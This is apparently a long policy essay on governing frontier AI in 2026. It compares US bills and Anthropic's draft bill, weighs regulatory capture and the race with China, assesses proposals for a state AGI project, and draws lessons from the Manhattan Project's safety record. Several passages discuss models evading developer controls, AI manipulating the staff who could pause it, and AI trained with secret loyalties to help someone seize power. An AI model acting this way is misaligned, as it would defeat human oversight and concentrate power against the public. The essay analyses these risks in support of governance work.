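The 50 percent threshold is far too high for an AI catastrophe, because the model leaves out harm to outsiders. If a failure also did harm to everyone else equal to 99 times the value of the prize, the same calculation would give a threshold of 0.5 percent. Two people who agree on the chance of failure can therefore disagree about regulation if one is thinking of a failed product and the other of a pandemic.

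### Three bills and a company's draft

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress by December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally, so it could cover a prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions against third parties. CAISI could require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain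 meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research. Violations would carry civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill's three sponsors include a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, which makes it the only bipartisan bill of the three.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a licensing law that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would formalise the control over releases that the Trump administration already exercises informally. However, if developers needed approval only at release, the law would do little about dangers inside the laboratory.

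Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the original July version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 53. It put developers that spent more on AI in higher tiers.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell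 the Commerce Department.

| Proposal | Who tests models | How the government could stop one | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary blocks it | Remain |
| MONITOR | Independent organisations | The regulator withholds approval | Remain |
| FRONTIER | Independent organisations | The government blocks it if dangerous | Remain |
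| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators whom developers may pay | The Commerce Department persuades a federal court | Overridden for frontier AI |

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law. A court deciding whether to block a model would not have to defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking it. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim does think the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures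 and automated AI research are good.

There is a case for involving a court, because a government that can block any model on its own authority can also use that power against a company it dislikes. That would increase the risk of power concentration. The court could review an order after the government had stopped the model, rather than before, so that the public would be safer while the judges deliberated.

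After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Senate negotiators have also discussed a bill that would override state laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the bill would also impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

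### Who writes the rules?

Anthropic's draft illustrates why critics worry about regulatory capture, in which an agency or a law comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Capture can mean rules so expensive to follow that only large companies can comply. The laws and bills on frontier AI mostly guard against this by exempting small developers or giving them lighter duties. So far, the industry's influence seems to have made rules weaker. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened SB 53 before it passed and that safety and liability provisions were dropped from the final law.

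The companies also employ many of the people who understand the subject. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. None of this is improper, but a regulator may find it hard to be tough on recent colleagues or possible future employers.

Companies could also capture their evaluators by paying them. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the companies they evaluate, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price.

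An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that he is right to worry and that better rules can fix the problem. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied factories that chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. AI regulators could copy all three measures.

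### Rules that arrive late

Legislation is slow compared with AI development. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Congress can move faster when it wants to. The sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act took seven weeks to go from a discussion draft to a bill, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, but introducing a bill is easier than passing one.

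The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If it became law in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. Hashim's October article cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who thinks AI might be fully able to improve itself in 2027. If that happens, the limits on automated research would come too late, and the government would have to rely mainly on emergency orders. A regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, but Congress could impose simple duties, such as incident reporting, at once.

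Aviation shows what regulation can achieve when it has decades to mature. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimate that airlines worldwide had one passenger death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a nearly 40-fold improvement. Better engines and navigation account for some of the improvement, but regulators also license aircraft before they carry passengers, and investigators publish the causes of accidents so that every airline can learn from them.

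The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) typically takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft. AI developers release new models every few months, so a licensing process of that length would be close to a ban. Even a mature regulatory system does not prevent every failure. The FAA had delegated much of the approval of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft and required changes. They could respond to an AI failure in the same way only if people can still shut the system down after it fails.

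### Would regulation hand the lead to China?

Opponents of regulation often argue that it would slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) rejects the three assumptions this argument depends on: that removing rules speeds up development, that the extra speed produces a lasting lead, and that the lead makes the country safer.

On the first point, Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. The United States still leads, but only by eight or nine months. Abiri's claim that good rules can speed up innovation relies partly on the example of environmental regulation, which research has generally found to have small effects on competitiveness. This suggests that modest duties would do little harm, but it is much weaker evidence about a licence that delays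 a frontier model for a year.

The third assumption is the most doubtful. People could lose control of models without safeguards, and such models can help terrorists and hostile states as well as a country's own army. Abiri concludes that if every country removes its rules to get ahead, all of them become less safe.

The rapid spread of AI is also a problem for regulation. If Chinese developers can match an American model within nine months, American precautions prevent misuse of that level of capability for only about nine months, unless China adopts similar rules or the precautions also make models harder to steal and copy. American rules still matter for preventing loss of control, because the leading developers reach each new level of danger first.

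How much a rule would shrink a country's lead depends on how long it delays that country's leading developers. If American companies are eight months ahead, a review that delayed them once by two months would leave them six months ahead. If every new generation took two months longer and Chinese developers kept up their pace, the lead would be gone after four generations. The objection therefore applies strongly to licensing or limits on pace that bind one country indefinitely, but only weakly to disclosure and incident reporting, which hardly delay a model.

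## Would a state-run project be safer than competing companies?

A regulator that slows American companies reduces their lead over China, and it has to monitor several companies at once. Supporters of a state project think the government could avoid both problems by pooling the companies' staff and chips under one command. The project might then be far enough ahead to take its time, and officials could order precautions instead of negotiating for them. But one organisation, closely tied to one government, would control the country's most capable AI.

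### From contracts to a merged laboratory

State control comes in degrees. At the mild end, the government pays companies for military versions of their models, much as it pays Lockheed Martin for aircraft. It can then ask for security clearances for key researchers, officials stationed inside the laboratories or a say over which foreign customers a company may serve. Part-ownership would give it more power. A "golden share" lets a government veto major decisions even if it owns little else, and a majority stake gives it control, as the US Treasury had over General Motors after the 2009 rescue. At the far end, the government could buy the companies outright or move all frontier work into a single national laboratory.

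Some analysts call the gradual build-up of such powers "soft nationalisation" and think it is much more likely than a sudden takeover. Adam Thierer uses the term more narrowly in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where "soft" nationalisation means equity stakes or profit-sharing deals and "hard" nationalisation means outright government ownership.

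State ownership is a poor guide to safety. A government could own half of every AI company and leave the managers alone, or it could own none of them and still control every large training run through security rules. Safety depends more on whether officials can order a halt and whether the laboratories still compete with domestic rivals.

### The Project, the Commission and Apollo

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described the best-known version of a state project in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series Situational Awareness, he predicts that the US government will be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. The formal arrangement might be a defence contract or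 a joint venture with the big cloud companies. Britain, Japan, South Korea and other allies would join, and companies could sell civilian products once the most dangerous period had passed.

Aschenbrenner offers this mainly as a forecast. He compares it to March 2020, when the United States went within weeks from playing down Covid to shutting down and spending more than a tenth of its GDP on the response. He expects a frightening demonstration of AI, or the discovery of Chinese spies in AI labs, to cause a similar reversal. So far the forecast has been only moderately accurate. The Hugging Face break-in was frightening, but the government responded mainly with the voluntary White House Accord.

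A similar idea became official advice in November 2024. The first of 32 recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved, is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission asked Congress for two specific measures: authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a "DX rating", the Pentagon's highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill a project's orders before anyone else's. Neither measure concerns alignment or protecting models from theft.

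Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. Despite its name, the programme could therefore involve only limited state control, with several contractors still racing each other. The Obsolete Newsletter, which covers AI politics, criticised the Commission for recommending a militarised race on "threadbare evidence".

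Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer the Apollo programme to the Manhattan Project as a model. Both cost about 0.4 percent of GDP a year, equivalent to $100 billion in 2025, but Apollo was public and civilian-led. An Apollo-style AGI programme would pay for safety research, alternatives to current AI designs, power stations, education and diplomacy with China. Chessen and Martell argue that a secret military project would destroy public trust in AI, just as the association with bombs destroyed trust in nuclear power.

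Openness would let outsiders check the programme's safety work. But this programme would fund companies and universities without merging them, so domestic companies would keep racing each other. Civilian leadership doesn't guarantee caution. Apollo was a civilian programme, but it was also a race against the Soviet Union, and three astronauts died in a fire during a launch rehearsal in 1967.

### The ownership debate of 2026

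By 2026 nationalisation was no longer a fringe idea. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes Sam Altman as saying it "might be better if building AGI were a government project". In June Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, warned other technology executives that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" AI laboratories, according to Fortune (2026).

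Senator Sanders made the most detailed proposal, three months before his bill to ban superintelligence. He would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, and put the shares in a public fund. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that the companies trained their models on everyone's work and that the public should share the wealth and the decisions. Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office says the public must be able to "slow it down".

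Such a fund could weaken the domestic race without merging the companies. An investor that owns half of every company gains little when one overtakes another, which is like lowering enmity in the race model. The commissioners could also press all the companies to slow down together. With only half the votes, however, they could block a proposal but couldn't pass one if the private shareholders united against it.

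The fund would also give the public a financial reason to oppose a pause. Sanders's office estimates that a 5 percent dividend would pay every American more than $1,000 a year. Anything that cut the companies' value would eventually cut those payments.

President Trump liked the idea of public stakes too. He had already taken government stakes in US Steel and Intel, and in June he said he would discuss similar arrangements with AI executives. Altman suggested that each leading AI company give the government 5 percent (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). OpenAI's share would have been worth about $42.6 billion. A stake that small gives the government little control over safety but an interest in the share price. Techdirt suspects that the companies' real motive would be to avoid attacks from the president (*The Party That Screams About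 The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies*, 2026).

The right and the left were each divided over what to do. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that more than 60 Trump allies, including Steve Bannon, asked the president to have the government test and approve powerful models before release, a form of licensing that would leave the companies in private hands. Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, opposed government equity stakes altogether. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* attacks both Trump and Sanders from a free-market position.

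On the left, *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defends public stakes for their "civic dividends", and Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026) defends the Sanders plan. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for the government to seize the companies under the Defense Production Act and pay their owners nothing. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories if investors abandon them. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI would still be competing. OpenAI was reportedly still seeking billions from investors in late September.

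Nationalising all the large AI companies at market prices would cost about $14 trillion, roughly twice what the federal government spends in a year, if a half stake in them is worth $7 trillion, as Sanders's office estimates. The Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" for property it takes, so Ackerman's plan would probably lead to years of litigation. A government that wanted control quickly could get it much more easily through contracts and security rules.

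### What one command could do

These ownership proposals are mostly about wealth and democratic control. The argument that a state project would prevent accidents depends on what a single organisation could do that rival companies can't.

A state project without domestic competitors could set the same safety limits for all American frontier work and keep to them, since no American rival could gain by ignoring them. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy, by contrast, allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it.

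Stronger security would protect a developer's safeguards, because a foreign state that steals a model's weights can run the model without them. Aschenbrenner thinks no private company could keep out Chinese intelligence once stealing the weights became its top priority. The government could vet researchers, monitor them constantly, restrict their freedom to leave and put guards around the data centres.

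In a state-run project, a chain of command would settle who makes the most dangerous decisions. Aschenbrenner compares a chief executive in charge of superintelligence to one in charge of nuclear weapons. He says the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and had to take him back within days. Courts, elections and laws have restrained governments for much longer than those structures have existed.

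The same chain of command could stop the work quickly. Aschenbrenner doubts that regulators could keep up once AI was rapidly improving itself. In his example, alignment tests give ambiguous results that might justify delaying the next training run by three months, just as spies report that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. Somebody would have to decide immediately, on poor evidence. A single leader could do so without persuading five companies, but could also decide to carry on. Aschenbrenner isn't confident that a government project would be competent.

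### Does a bigger lead buy time?

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, which researches how society might handle advanced AI, expects that having a single project would reduce racing between Western developers. But the improvement may be modest, because teams inside the project could still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competing companies also have good reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

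The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Speeding up early could give a country a larger lead, which could let it go more slowly later, between human-level AI and superintelligence, when extra safety work is most valuable.

Suppose American developers would reach human-level AI eight months before Chinese developers, and either side could then reach superintelligence in six months at full speed. The Americans could spend 14 months on that last stage without falling behind. If a merger got them to human-level AI four months sooner, they could spend 18 months on it.

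But China might merge its own laboratories in response. If its merger also saved four months, the Americans would again have 14 months for the last stage, and human-level AI would arrive four months earlier in both countries, leaving researchers less time to prepare. If bureaucracy meant the American merger saved only two months while China's saved four, the Americans would have 12 months for the last stage, two fewer than if neither country had merged its laboratories.

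By Epoch AI's figures, merging the five top American developers at the end of 2025 would have created a project with at least 2.4 times as much computing capacity as OpenAI was using alone. That gain is large but would happen only once. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, better methods provide the same gain in about six months. The companies also need much of their capacity to serve customers, and the project would have to keep serving them or cut them off.

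Even a long lead is useful only if leaders are willing to use it to slow down. Forethought warns that a government that created a project to beat China might find this politically harder at the crucial time. The head of a programme "dedicated to racing", in the Commission's words, would have to explain to Congress why it had stopped, perhaps citing test results that only a few specialists understood.

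### One target or several?

When several companies have frontier models, a thief needs to break into only one of them. Suppose five companies with equally good models each have a 10 percent chance of losing their weights to a foreign state. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one company loses its weights is 41 percent. A single state project could be four times as likely as any one company to lose its weights, and the overall risk of theft would still be no higher.

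Forethought agrees that a merged project would probably be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer security systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But foreign states would attack it harder and perhaps earlier, before its defences were ready. A very large project might even have more weak points than several small ones, because every extra employee and building gives spies another way in.

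Security is a better argument for merging the companies' projects when the likely thief is a terrorist group or a small state, since better defences could stop most of them. China has the skill to keep trying, and a merger would give it more reason to. Forethought also thinks the government could provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them, without merging them. If that works, security is a reason for the state to protect AI laboratories but only a weak reason to control them.

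### Power in one place

A single project would have more staff and chips than any company has now. Fewer outside experts would be able to notice and expose misconduct. No competitor would force the project to sell its best systems, so everyone else might have access only to much weaker AI. A president can follow one project closely more easily than five, so the project's leaders and the government would probably become less independent of each other.

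Together these changes would make it easier for a small group to seize power. Forethought worries especially about secret loyalties, where someone trains an AI system to serve a particular person while it appears to serve its official users. Rival developers would have the skill and motive to look for such a system, but in a single secret project, the people responsible for looking might work for the person who installed it.

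Aschenbrenner replies that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to. Americans rely on laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders to prevent this, rather than giving private companies their own nuclear arsenals. He would have the Senate confirm the project's key officials. He thinks private superintelligence would be more dangerous, since a chief executive might be able to overthrow the government.

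That is a strong reason not to leave superintelligence to one dominant company, but it doesn't justify merging all the companies. Forethought suggests restricting a central project to pretraining and safety testing, and requiring it to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which could adapt and sell them. But leaders could abandon these rules more easily than a company can escape its competitors, and Forethought had seen no plan that seemed nearly robust enough.

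Forethought tentatively judges that merging would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It stresses its uncertainty and lists several ways it could be wrong. For example, good regulation of separate companies might be unattainable, or China might be unable to speed up. By the end of 2026, good regulation looked less attainable than it had in 2024, since the federal government still had only voluntary safety commitments from the companies.

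The judgement also depends on how likely misaligned AI is to cause a catastrophe. Forethought puts the chance below 10 percent. Suppose a merger would cut that chance by a quarter but add three percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the merger is worthwhile only when the original chance of an AI catastrophe is above 12 percent. Someone who puts it at 40 percent could accept everything Forethought says about power and still want a merger.

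Aschenbrenner considers a state project inevitable, which would leave only its design to debate. Forethought disagrees, arguing that rising training costs may reduce the number of developers, but the market can support at least two if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build. The government will get involved for national security reasons, but it can achieve much of what it wants through contracts. Forethought does accept that if a state project is coming anyway, planning it early would be better than improvising one in a crisis.

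### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should create a central project and asks how to make one less dangerous. The paper draws on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, but doesn't report how many. It mentions four priorities but lists only three: keep assessing how difficult alignment is, keep the option of abandoning the race, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI. It proposes seven project features to serve these priorities.

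| Feature | Main measures | Cost to a government in a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Staff report dangerous abilities quickly and can dissent anonymously | Little time, some embarrassment |
| Pause protocols | Any technical employee can halt a training run, and longer halts need senior approval | Lost training time |
| Board oversight | Independent experts approve or refuse new models and new uses | Leaders lose the final say |
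| Audit and risk monitoring | Separate teams test the safeguards and estimate the chance of catastrophe | Extra staff and unwelcome estimates |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts track rivals and plan for crises, including a coup from inside the project | Little |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with AI treaties | Money, but little delay |
| Automated research plan | The board limits how far AI may speed up research | Much of the project's speed |

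Several of these come from other dangerous industries. At Toyota, any worker who suspects a fault can pull a cord that stops the production line. In Hastings-Woodhouse's version, a junior researcher would contact a designated colleague, who would stop the run. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The researcher might have to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams within an hour, and a credible threat would reach the board within several more hours.

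The board would be the strongest safeguard. Congress would give it legal power to block a training run at a new scale or the use of a finished model inside the project. Before each major step, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the step was safe enough. A supermajority of the board would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for systems much more advanced than today's. Following the rules strictly would therefore delay AGI, and she thinks the project should accept that delay.

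A government in a hurry probably wouldn't adopt the proposal intact. It would keep the features that give its leaders useful information, such as fast reporting and intelligence on rivals, but would probably weaken those that let others overrule its leaders or that slow the project down. The board's veto and the limit on automated research would come under the most pressure. Officials might keep the board but make its decisions advisory, as with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, one of the models for the proposal. The Energy Department can decline that board's recommendations. The verification project might quietly lose its funding, because leaders who expect to win a race have little interest in a treaty to end it.

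Congress could make this harder by writing the board's powers into the law that creates the project and withholding money if the project ignores the board. Congress would have to do so at the start, when the pressure to begin quickly would be greatest.

### Liberty and efficiency

Thierer rejects even a well-designed project. He thinks markets reveal what works because many firms try different ideas and most of them fail. Once the government part-owns AI, officials must decide which companies to support and which technical approaches and uses to pursue. The R Street Institute article argues that government control of earlier communications technologies harmed competition, innovation and free speech. Thierer would deal with AI's problems through broad taxes or regulation that applies to everyone.

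Aschenbrenner answers that military control of a technology doesn't have to exclude private business permanently. Boeing built the B-47 and B-52 bombers for the military, then used what it had learned to make the 707 airliner. Someone worried about loss of control can add that competing companies improve their products by learning from failures, which works only if people survive the failures and can correct them.

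Slow procurement and many layers of approval might make a state project safer by giving researchers more time, but they could also slow down safety work. A single project might also commit to one approach to alignment that turned out to be wrong, whereas competing companies would probably try several. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving each line of safety research its own team to preserve some of that variety, though all the teams would still depend on the same leaders for money and chips.

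The objection about speech is harder to answer. People increasingly get information from AI models, and a government that controlled the best ones could influence that information. Letting many companies adapt the project's models would help, provided the government did not dictate how.

### Dissent when AI does the research

In 2026 the public learned about many of the dangers inside AI companies from employees. OpenAI staff disclosed the warnings they had sent before the Hugging Face break-in. According to Ackerman, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and said that both it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". A researcher in a secret state project could face prosecution for similar disclosures, and would have no domestic competitor to join.

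Hastings-Woodhouse would give such researchers an official way to object. The proposal is based on a Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedure in which a panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews a technical disagreement. The employee can stay anonymous by sending a representative and can appeal the result. Existing law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove for a system nobody fully understands. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

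All this assumes that people are doing the work. Staff can restrain their leaders today because the project can't build something if enough of them refuse. Once AI systems do most of the research, leaders can carry on without the objectors, and fewer people see enough of the work to know what to object to. Aschenbrenner says in a footnote that a private company's chief executive could attempt a coup without the staff's cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. The same would be true of a state project, which weakens his argument that officers who refuse illegal orders would keep it in check.

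Speed makes the problem worse. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that if AI made development 30 times as fast, people might need to do at least 30 times as much checking to keep up. In the four weeks a panel took to consider a complaint, the project would make as much progress as it used to make in more than two years. Employees would therefore need the power to stop the work before the panel met, and the project would need a firm limit on how much AI could speed it up.

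Developers could also train the AI systems that do the research to refuse illegal orders and report suspicious ones. But whoever controls the training could remove that behaviour or add a secret loyalty. Private companies will face the same problem as they automate, though each still has competitors and a government with capable AI of their own. In a state project, the board and Congress would need their own experts with direct access to the training records, because there might be no employees left who could warn them.

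## What does the record of the Manhattan Project show?

The Manhattan Project is the usual model for a state AGI project, and historians know in detail how it handled danger, dissent and secrets. The army ran it in secret and in a hurry, the conditions that most worry critics of a state project. It is only one case, but it shows which of their worries have come true before.

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) divides the American effort into two halves. In the first, a small committee spent $15 million over about three years and made little progress. Its head, Lyman Briggs, filed away a British report on how to build a uranium bomb without showing it to his scientists. General Leslie Groves took over in September 1942. The project then spent about $1.8 billion in three years and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. It exploded the first atomic bomb in the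 New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test.

### Could a test set the air on fire?

In the summer of 1942, a group of physicists led by Robert Oppenheimer, later the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, was studying bomb designs. One of them, Edward Teller, noticed that an explosion would create heat never before seen on Earth. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would heat the surrounding air until the whole atmosphere burned. Oppenheimer took the idea seriously and told his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that Nazi slavery would be better than running such a risk. The group immediately did more calculations, which convinced Teller and the others that this could not happen.

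The fullest surviving version of the argument is LA-602, a report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote for Los Alamos in August 1946. A fire can spread through the air only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Most of the loss comes from hot electrons, which give off radiation that escapes through the transparent air. The three physicists compared the gains and losses at different temperatures. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately overestimated the danger by assuming that nuclei reacted whenever they touched.

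Even so, the losses were always larger than the gains, but at a little over 100 billion degrees they were only about 1.6 times as large, which the physicists called disquieting. Heating enough air to that temperature, however, would require completely fissioning about 1.5 million kilograms of bomb material, and only about one kilogram fissioned at Trinity. The physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

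They wrote this 13 months after the test, so the project may have relied on somewhat different reasoning in 1945. Compton reportedly said later that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2000) doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. If Compton did use that limit, he chose it for everyone on Earth without asking them. By the eve of the test the subject had become a joke. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), the physicist Enrico Fermi took bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world. Groves was annoyed at first but later decided that the talk had calmed people's nerves.

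Wartime secrecy prevented anyone outside the project from checking the calculations, and the people who did check them wanted the bomb to work. Ord suggests that even a secret project could have had a second team repeat the analysis independently and a "red team" make the strongest case against going ahead.

An error nine years later shows why a second opinion might have mattered. Before the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in 1954, scientists at Los Alamos assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb, lithium-7, would contribute no energy. It contributed more than the form they were counting on, and the explosion was three times as powerful as predicted. The scientists had overlooked an entire reaction, and the ignition argument was also most likely to fail because of an overlooked reaction. A threefold error alone would not have mattered there, because the safety margin was enormous. In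 1979, physicists at another American weapons laboratory published a more thorough analysis that ruled out ignition of the air or the oceans.

### Accidents and contamination

Los Alamos scientists needed to know how much plutonium would start a chain reaction, and they found out by assembling it by hand. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian was working alone late at night, stacking metal bricks around a plutonium core to reflect neutrons back into it. The Nuclear Museum's *The Dragon Bites Twice* describes how a counter showed that one more brick would be too many, and how he dropped the brick while moving it away. He took the pile apart, which exposed him to more radiation, and died 25 days later.

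Nine months after that accident, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment. He was using a screwdriver to keep two half-shells apart around a plutonium core when the screwdriver slipped. An observer saw a blue light and felt a wave of heat, according to the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*. Slotin knocked the halves apart and died nine days later. Two others in the room received heavy doses of radiation. The laboratory stopped doing these experiments by hand and started controlling them from a distance only after this accident.

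Two deaths are few for a project of this size, but the laboratory's slow response to the first is worrying. Japan had announced its surrender six days before Daghlian's accident, so the race to end the war can't explain why the laboratory allowed the same method for another nine months. This suggests that habits formed in an emergency can continue after it ends.

Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State, exposed far more people to radiation. Used reactor fuel contains radioactive iodine-131, half of which decays every eight days, so letting the fuel cool for 80 days before processing cuts the iodine about a thousandfold. The National Research Council found that Hanford, in its first few years, processed fuel after only a few days of cooling because plutonium was urgently needed. This was the main reason the plant released about 685,000 curies of iodine-131 between 1944 and 1947. Operators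 later let the fuel cool for about six months.

The iodine settled on pasture and got into milk. The Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction Project's *Radiation Dose Estimates from Hanford Radioactive Material Releases to the Air* (1994) estimates that an infant in the worst-affected area, drinking milk from a family cow on fresh pasture, received a thyroid dose of about 192 rad in 1945, though the true figure could be from 45 to 824 rad. Nobody monitored the milk, because scientists did not recognise it as a route of exposure until the mid-1950s. The public learned the details only in 1986, when the Energy Department released thousands of pages of records.

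It is less clear how much harm this did. The CDC's *HTDS Guide* reports that thyroid disease was about equally common among people with high and low estimated doses. Any extra risk was probably too small for the study to detect. But the people who chose to hurry did not know that at the time, and the families downwind had no say in the decision.

Secrecy also put the project's own workers in danger. Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, often told a story, repeated in Going Postal's *Richard Phillips Feynman*, about workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant who moved containers of uranium solution without knowing that too much in one place could start a chain reaction. The army did not want them to know what they were making. Feynman said that Los Alamos could not be responsible for the plant's safety unless he was allowed to explain the danger, and he got permission.

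### When Germany proved to have no bomb

Many of the scientists had joined because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, but Germany gave up serious work on a bomb in 1942. The Americans did surprisingly little spying on the German programme until after the D-Day landings of June 1944, so they spent about two years competing with a programme that had largely stopped.

Ignorance of Germany's plans also led to work on another weapon. In 1943 some leading scientists feared that Germany might poison Allied food with radioactive material from a reactor, and they began theoretical work on poisoning German food in the same way. They stopped when analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to try it. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams can be safer when they know less about each other, but here ignorance encouraged dangerous research. Ord adds that information could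 have done harm too, since Germany would probably have expanded its programme if it had known how far the Americans had got.

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos from Britain. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. Rotblat left the project after it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The head of security told him not to discuss his reasons for leaving with anyone, so his colleagues could not weigh them.

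The scientists who stayed most often told Rotblat that they were curious to see whether the calculations were right. Some thought that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. By his account, most scientists had no moral objection and were content to let other people decide how to use their work. Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash* attributes their decision to carry on largely to "inertia", as they had come so far and wanted to see the result.

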